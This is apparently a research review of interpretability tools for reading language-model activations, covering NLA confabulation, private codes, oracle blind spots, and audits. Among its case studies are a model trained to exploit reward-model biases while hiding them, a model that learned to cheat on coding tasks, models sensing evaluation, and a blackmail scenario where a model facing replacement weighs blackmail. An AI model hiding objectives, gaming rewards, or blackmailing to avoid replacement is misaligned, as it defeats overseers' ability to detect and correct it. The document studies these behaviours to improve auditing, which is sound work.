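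Li and colleagues suggest a test that would work on ordinary facts. Researchers could collect questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same text. If adding the target's activations changes the verbalizer's answer to match the target's, the verbalizer is probably drawing on the target's knowledge.

### False claims in NLA descriptions

An NLA writes descriptions instead of answering questions, and those descriptions contain many confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims and checked them against the passage. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records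 included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation got worse. The share of claims that the source text didn't support, and the share of the description those claims took up, rose by as much as 11 percentage points. By the end of training, 78% to 84% of claims were unsupported. For the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, the range was 76% to 93%.

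One source text contained the sentence "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's description correctly indicated that the passage gives someone's real name, but it offered three different names, all wrong.

The judge in this study counted a claim as unsupported unless the text stated or implied it, so a correct report of something the target model had inferred for itself could count against the NLA. This strict standard and the choice of models may each explain part of the gap between the two studies, but the invented names would be errors even under a looser standard.

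Yet the descriptions are informative. A language model that saw only the description correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the source text, and picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can apparently get most of its details wrong and still convey what kind of text the model was processing.

Much of this information is about the input, which the researcher already has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of the tests they used to track their NLAs' progress. Their NLAs are also first trained to write summaries of the text, and the finished descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from it. In *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), Chalnev calls the outputs of a similar system he developed plausible but "very lossy", and considers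 them mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

### What the reconstruction score depends on

If false claims made reconstruction worse, training should remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the effect of claims by deleting them one at a time and rebuilding the activation from the rest. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim, so some false claims seem to help. Both trends were noisy, and reconstruction error isn't a reliable test of whether a particular claim is true.

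Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims instead of deleting them. The audit covered 1,517 specific claims by the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, the one with the 93% figure in Lek and colleagues' study. It replaced each claim with a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction suffered:

r = (similarity to the real activation − floor) / (1 − floor)

effect of a claim = r with the original claim − r with the altered claim

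The similarity is a cosine, and the floor is the average similarity to activations from unrelated texts, so an r of 0 is no better than chance and an r of 1 is perfect. Suppose the floor is 0.4 and a description reaches a similarity of 0.90, which gives an r of 0.83. If changing a name reduces the similarity to 0.894, r falls by 0.01. That is below the audit's lowest threshold of 0.02, so the claim would count as having no effect.

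The NLA's descriptions had an average score of 0.84, but only 4.2% of claims had an effect above 0.02, and 2.1% had an effect above 0.05. Paraphrasing a description barely changed its score, while masking its content words lowered it sharply. So the score must depend mostly on the general subject and very little on any one detail.

Dingeto treats about 2% as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a check with a topic that the activation was known to encode, the test detected the topic only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 to correct for this gives 7.5%. The correction is crude because the check used a topic and the audit used details, but it suggests that a more sensitive test would still find most claims irrelevant to the score.

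The activation may not contain most of these details. Linear probes were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as they were at recovering the general subject. If a name is missing from the activation, the verbalizer has to make one up or leave it out, and the reconstruction score does little to reward omission.

Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction. The reward went up, but a separate audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted as a claim.

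### Private codes

A false claim can also affect the reconstruction too much if the verbalizer and reconstructor have developed a private code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the sword is silver" whenever a story takes place in a forest. The reconstructor could learn to rebuild a forest activation from that phrase, and the reconstruction score would be high even if the story had no sword.

Dingeto looked for such codes in small models trained on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, where the true content of every activation is known. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. In one run, the code used a detail from later in the text than the activation, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

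An independent reconstructor, which had not been trained on the verbalizer's descriptions, revealed the codes. Of the coded claims, 53% to 89% affected the original reconstructor's output, but only 8% to 23% affected the independent one's. True claims kept their effect, which they would not have done if the independent reconstructor were simply weaker.

These were toy models, and the evidence from full-size NLAs is more reassuring. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested a released NLA based on Qwen2.5 7B by having another language model reword its descriptions. The rewording did only 2.1% as much damage as swapping in the description of a different conversation. This result agrees with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own paraphrasing tests, so the released NLAs seem to rely on the ordinary meaning of their words.

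### Identifying an activation without describing it

A plain-English description can still do well on one test and poorly on another. In the same paper's main experiment, the NLA's reconstructor turned several candidate descriptions into vectors to find which was closest to the real activation. The NLA's own description was closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It was closer than a copy of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, this isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

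A human reader should do worse, because the reconstructor had the real activation to compare against. However, the experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true. If the original already contained an invented name, replacing it with another invented name shouldn't lower the score. NLAs often confabulate, so some of the 35 comparisons may have been between two false descriptions.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues more generally that the reconstruction score doesn't test every claim in a description. Suppose one claim is that an activation responds to words such as "sorry", and another is that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. If the claim about "sorry" is enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, the claim about bad news can be true, false or missing without affecting the score. A false account of the activation's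 purpose would lower the score only if its words happened to move the reconstruction away from the real vector.

The paper interprets the deletion results the same way. Related false claims help more than unrelated ones because their words point to the right region of activation space, and true claims help most because they usually point closest to it. On this interpretation, the score measures closeness to that region, which often correlates with truth when a claim is about the text.

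Editing a description can change the model's behaviour, as when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rewarded" with "penalized". The paper accepts that such words identify something the model uses. But the researchers learned this by steering the model, and would not have learned it from the reconstruction score alone.

This seems right, and it matters most for claims about what the model intends or believes. The deletion test and Dingeto's audit both used the input text as the standard of truth, so neither measures how often an NLA is right about the model's aims. People can check a claim about the text themselves, but checking a claim about a hidden aim requires a separate experiment, and for some aims nobody knows what that experiment would be.

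### Blind spots in activation oracles

Oracles also confabulate, and leading questions can make this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle they had trained why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks. The oracle replied with an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. Simple changes to a question's wording also shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%.

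An oracle can also learn to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to give hints about a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from different copies, using the same training questions each time.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Names the exact word | Names the word or something close |
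|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3 8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

(These results are for copies that trained only on the word game and were willing to give hints. All the oracles did worse on copies that had learned to refuse, and the differences were smaller.)

The blind spot is specific to the secret word, not the model. When one copy had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on "leaf" activations gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on "moon" activations did the reverse. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore its secret word because the word was present in the activations throughout training but hardly ever part of the right answer.

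The secret word does seem to reach the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's late layers identified it well above chance, although a logit lens on the same layers often ranked it poorly. The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each secret word belonged to particular fine-tuned copies, so the probe could have learned to recognise the copy instead of the word. Undoing the oracle's training a few layers at a time gives better evidence. Removing the changes to layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability most consistently, so those changes were probably suppressing information the oracle had.

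The study covers one model and five words, and a real hidden goal may behave differently. Its results are still a good reason not to rely only on an oracle trained on the model under suspicion. An oracle trained on the original model was much better at finding the secret, and it is often available.

### Checking whether a claim recurs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read NLA descriptions for their themes and to trust a detail more when it recurs. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the earlier descriptions. The recurring claims were more likely to be true.

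This check takes little effort and should catch details that the verbalizer makes up at random. It is less useful against guesses based on the context. Neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text, so a verbalizer that associates a dynasty with a famous king could mention him at every token.

### Training on a range of possible activations

Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction objective. In a standard NLA, the reconstructor must output a single vector, so a partly informative description doesn't always reduce its error. Suppose activations point right, left, up or down equally often, and the description is "horizontal". This rules out up and down, but right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do. The best single guess is therefore still zero, and the expected squared error is the same with or without the description.

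Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

noisy copy = a × activation + b × random noise, with a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor has to remove the noise using the description. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as right. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor does across many noise levels.

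| Model | Claims without support: NLA | Claims without support: Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy: NLA | Classification accuracy: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions are about as useful as before and contain fewer unsupported claims, though at least 60% of the claims still lack support. On two of the three models, Flow-NLA was slightly worse at predicting whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The theory explains why the new reward captures more information about activations, but not why confabulation should fall. The reward never compares the description with the text, so a false detail can still be rewarded.

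### Freezing the reconstructor

The oracle lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, stops the reconstructor from adapting to the verbalizer. The researchers train the reconstructor to turn any short phrase into the direction that the template lens would give it, then freeze it before training the oracle. They use reinforcement learning to train the oracle to propose phrases whose directions, in positive amounts only, add up to the activation.

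A private code is harder to develop under these conditions because the frozen reconstructor can't learn a special meaning for "the sword is silver". The oracle could still find phrases that the reconstructor happens to convert into useful directions. The researchers suspect that the oracle lens confabulates less than NLAs do, but they don't measure this. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* doesn't measure it either, because its test checks only whether the lens finds a concept that the model needs for its answer.

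In the test where a model discovers an executive's affair, the oracle's readings include "expose his affair and" at an innocuous word in an email's sign-off. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system will be wiped, the oracle gives "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the target model continue the text from that point, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago", so the oracle wasn't predicting the next words. But the oracle could have been adding its own comment on the situation, a possibility that Li and colleagues' experiments raise for every verbalizer.

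The frozen reconstructor also recovers less. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens explains 31% of the variance in activations, after a rescaling that gives every direction equal weight. NLAs explain 60% to 80% without that rescaling, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the researchers call the loss of accuracy considerable. They suggest the lens may capture only the content the model is ready to put into words.

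### Changing the target model

Dingeto prefers to solve this by training the target model so that chosen information stays easy to read. During training, small linear classifiers predict that information from the model's activations, and the model's loss includes their errors. In the toy models, new verbalizers then stated the chosen information correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

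This approach can't help someone explain a finished model, and researchers must decide in advance what they will want to read. It also worked less well on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Newly trained linear probes detected the chosen content almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a new verbalizer trained on the same model's activations stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time.

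## Which explanations help someone investigating a model?

Usefulness has to be tested separately from accuracy, because a description full of invented details can still lead an investigator to a true hypothesis, and an accurate one may add nothing for someone who has already read the transcript. These tests compare how well people or AI agents work something out with and without a tool.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Once, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in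 the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

They might have reached this hypothesis without the NLA. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour and asked for the five most likely causes. Faulty data of this kind was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. Three other NLA case studies gave similar results. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. A list of guesses doesn't show which one is right, but the NLA didn't either, so the researchers who used it still had to check the training data.

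### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden behavior they already knew. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a model's responses during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and hide this.

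The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the run, it could talk to the model, search the training data, and use an SAE or an NLA. It had to explain why the model behaved oddly and list as many odd habits as it could. To succeed, its report had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched theirs on 22 reports. They had also extended an earlier rubric to accept evidence from the model's internals. This change made the test fairer to interpretability tools, but it also made it easier for them to succeed.

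Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without any training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. It didn't help when they could search only the first-stage data, because they searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost at once. Agents did worse with all the data than with the first-stage data alone because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found.

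The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had entries for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text without the fake documents, and an SAE is unlikely to learn an entry for a concept that its training texts rarely contain. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the fake documents, but that SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search those documents.

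The NLA had no such gap because its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, which had read the fake documents. Some of its descriptions named the Oxford study. When Li and colleagues tested verbalizers on invented biographies, the verbalizers' own knowledge caused errors, but here that knowledge helped because it came from the model under investigation. An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned may not mind whether a fact came from the activation or from the verbalizer's memory. But because the fact could have come from memory, the descriptions are weaker evidence that the model represented the study while it was writing a recipe.

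Bersia and Gaintseva had found the opposite with activation oracles, which did worst when trained on a model with the same secret word. NLAs may avoid this weakness because their training rewards any words that help rebuild the activation.

The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

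### The Jacobian lens on the same kind of model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to a model trained in the same way. At the start of the model's response, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" In a comparison model without the hidden objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. The logit lens found neither word in the model with the objective.

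A lens can't recall a fake study and write about it, so this result makes it more likely that the activations themselves contained something about reward models. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor would have had to notice them in a list of mostly ordinary words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

The paper also examines a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked for a function to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the response. Such words were already common in the lens's output after the model had been trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. Such a reading can therefore show that training has introduced a concept without showing that the model acts on it.

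In another experiment, an agent based on Opus 4.6 assessed 18 claims about six transcripts, using readings from the Jacobian lens, an NLA or an SAE. The agent did about as well with the lens as with the NLA on four transcripts. It did much worse with the lens on the other two, which were the Russian reply (6.0 out of 10, compared with 9.9 with the NLA) and a case where the model gave an even number to earn a reward (4.5, compared with 10.0).

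In the Russian case, the lens showed nothing specific to Russian before the word "vodka", so the agent rejected the claim that the model had already linked the user with Russian. The grader marked this wrong because its answer key came from the NLA study. The lens may have missed the concept, but the NLA may also have placed it too early.

### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Auditors also want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, which it may never mention. If it behaves well only because it recognises a test, it may behave worse in real use. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. It decides against blackmail without mentioning a test in its reasoning, but one NLA description reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

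To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The language model's judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers changed the situation in three ways that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion.

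| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare 16 evaluations with real use | More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 evaluations, compared with 4% for real coding sessions |
| Steer activations towards or away from "this is a test" | The measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewrite 11 sets of prompts to look more realistic | The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some changes were within the noise |

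In 7 of the 10 evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned being tested. The only two coding sessions that counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations.

These results support comparisons between situations, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. A transcript counts as aware if at least one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, which is an arbitrary threshold. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, 39% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens, but only 10% with 10 tokens. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the method flagged, partly because the 50 tokens often came from outside the relevant passage.

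The manipulations also leave some doubt. Evaluations and realistic prompts differ in wording, so someone who read only the transcripts might find the same pattern. Steering keeps the prompt the same but adds the concept of a test to the activations. The steering result shows that the NLA can detect this concept, but it doesn't show that the model believed it was in a test before the steering.

A separate measure based on the Jacobian lens gives similar results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* rates each activation by how much higher the lens scores "fictional" and "simulation" than 100 unrelated words. This rating separated activations that the NLA had flagged from others with an AUROC of 0.853. It also responded to steering as expected on all six evaluations and fell on all 11 sets of realistic prompts, clearly on eight. The lens has no verbalizer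 that could add content of its own, so this agreement makes it less likely that the suspicion in the NLA's explanations came from its verbalizer rather than from the activations.

The researchers also deleted the lens's directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through versions of the blackmail test. The share of runs in which it openly called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model evidently uses these directions, though it still refused in 93% of runs.

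### SAE probes and ordinary probes

The audit tested SAEs on a concept that their training data lacked. SAEs should be more likely to help with common concepts, especially when there are few labelled examples. A probe that uses a few meaningful SAE entries has fewer ways to learn an accidental pattern than one that uses thousands of raw numbers.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE entries that differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that use activations directly, including a linear probe and a small neural network.

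One study tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would help someone who already had the standard methods. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on new examples, first with SAE probes excluded and then with them included. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was the best choice on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average result. SAE probes also gave no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, ordinary linear probes did better than SAE probes when some labels were wrong and when the test texts differed from the training texts.

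At about the same time, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more practical test. They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with tricks that the probes had not seen in training. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A single SAE entry couldn't fit the training examples, and a probe on about 20 entries fitted them but did clearly worse on new tricks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

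Even an ordinary probe did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the real activation, so the SAE must have been losing some of the relevant information. The team decided to prioritize SAE research less, partly because other groups had reported similarly disappointing results.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. An SAE probe made it easy to see that the harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, such as closing brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could often reveal such flaws too, but Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

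These results count against SAEs but not against trained explainers in general, since the linear probes that beat them are also trained. They also provide little evidence about using an SAE to find an unexpected concept, which a probe can't do.

### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

A good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict when the behaviour will stop. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a system that looks for odd responses to real prompts and tests their causes by editing the prompts. For example, one prompt contained a short program with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently caused the error, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b".

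The researchers turned these experiments into a test for interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and estimates the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It can also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts.

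| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3 8B as the target either, or when the researchers varied the number of requests and tokens. The researchers also had another AI agent spend a night trying to improve the prompts, without success.

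The tools changed the predictions, but made them worse about as often as they made them better. In one case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals and chose the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for another function. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. This made the predictor think that changing the default would have no effect, but the change stopped the behaviour entirely. In another case, Gemma recommended a model that can't write text for use in a chatbot. The NLA's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented this limitation, and the predictor correctly concluded that a reminder about what chatbots do wouldn't help.

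Descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. A judge found an explicit link in only 3 of 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could get from the transcript. The activations may contain the causal link in a form these tools don't reveal, or they may not contain it at all, in which case explaining it would require tracing the computation through the weights.

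The study did not test the logit or Jacobian lens, transcoders or attribution graphs. It also excluded steering and activation patching, because an intervention could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was meant to predict. The negative result therefore applies to three kinds of trained explainer, and doesn't show that methods built only from the model's own weights would do better.

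The CHIVE result need not conflict with the success of NLAs in the audit, because the cause lies in a different place in each task. In the audit, a request for a recipe doesn't mention "reward-model bias", so the phrase stands out when it appears in a description. In CHIVE, the cause is part of the prompt, and the predictor has to work out which part matters. The same difference may explain why activation oracles can find secret words in fine-tuned models but don't help in CHIVE.

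The researchers' summary, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, notes that developers often use these tools when nobody can run a clean experiment. For example, it is hard to write a realistic test in which a model could kill someone. The tools may be more useful in such cases, but the summary recommends treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive. It also notes that most published case studies don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could learn from the transcript.

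CHIVE's experiments also make good training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Both were nearly as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen3 8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3 8B did, and Qwen3 8B learned to predict Llama's as well as Llama did. Li, Guo and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task, so the advantage may not extend to more varied behaviour.

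### Skills that decline as an NLA trains

NLAs are trained to rebuild activations, which may not be what an auditor needs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked several skills during training on Qwen3 8B. One set of tests asked for a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, which Qwen can't reliably report from a text. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text. The descriptions evidently drew out information that Qwen didn't use when asked directly.

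This is a rare case in which a tool beat a reader that had only the text, but the reader was Qwen, a small model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might gain little from the tool.

In another test, a judge uses an NLA description to work out why Qwen gave a wrong answer. Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. The judge estimates whether the mark misled Qwen or Qwen would have made the same mistake without it. A third test checks for signs that Qwen has made up a missing fact, such as the result of a failed search. Its results varied too much between training runs to be used to compare different NLAs.

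All the skills in the comparison improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps, but then they diverged.

| Test | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Secret words, concepts added by steering | Kept improving for most of training |
| Misleading marks, blogger's age | Roughly flat |
| Period of a book, method used to solve a maths problem | Declined |

The declines happened even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that descriptions have limited space, so details that help the reconstructor can displace details that help an auditor. The flat results may mean that the activations contain little more information that would help an auditor. This would fit with CHIVE, since the test with misleading marks also involves working out what the model would have done with a different prompt.

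Most of the scores improved when the verbalizer was given activations from many layers and a summary of earlier positions, then briefly rewarded for true claims at the end of training. This reward made claims about the text more accurate but made the NLA less sensitive to steering. When the reward was applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

### The cost of a reading

An investigator may need to check thousands of activations, so the compute needed for each reading matters. The table gives rough figures for an 8-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

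| Explainer | Multiplications to read one activation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 |
| SAE with 65,536 entries | 268 million |
| Jacobian lens | 541 million |
| NLA | about 4 trillion |

The lens multiplies by one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for each layer it reads, but most of its computation goes to scoring the whole vocabulary. The NLA figure is based on generating about 500 tokens, each of which uses all 8 billion parameters once. At that rate, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million generated tokens for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a much longer transcript.

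The lens is also cheaper to prepare than an SAE or an NLA, because it needs no training.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the compute NLAs need by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This worked well for made-up facts, because signs of fabrication appear throughout the passage, but badly for secret words, which appear most often in the NLA's description of one position and were diluted by averaging.

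When changing the prompt can settle a question, an investigator can simply do that, and it is sometimes cheaper than using any of these tools. A full CHIVE investigation, with 10 to 15 prompt edits, costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the target.
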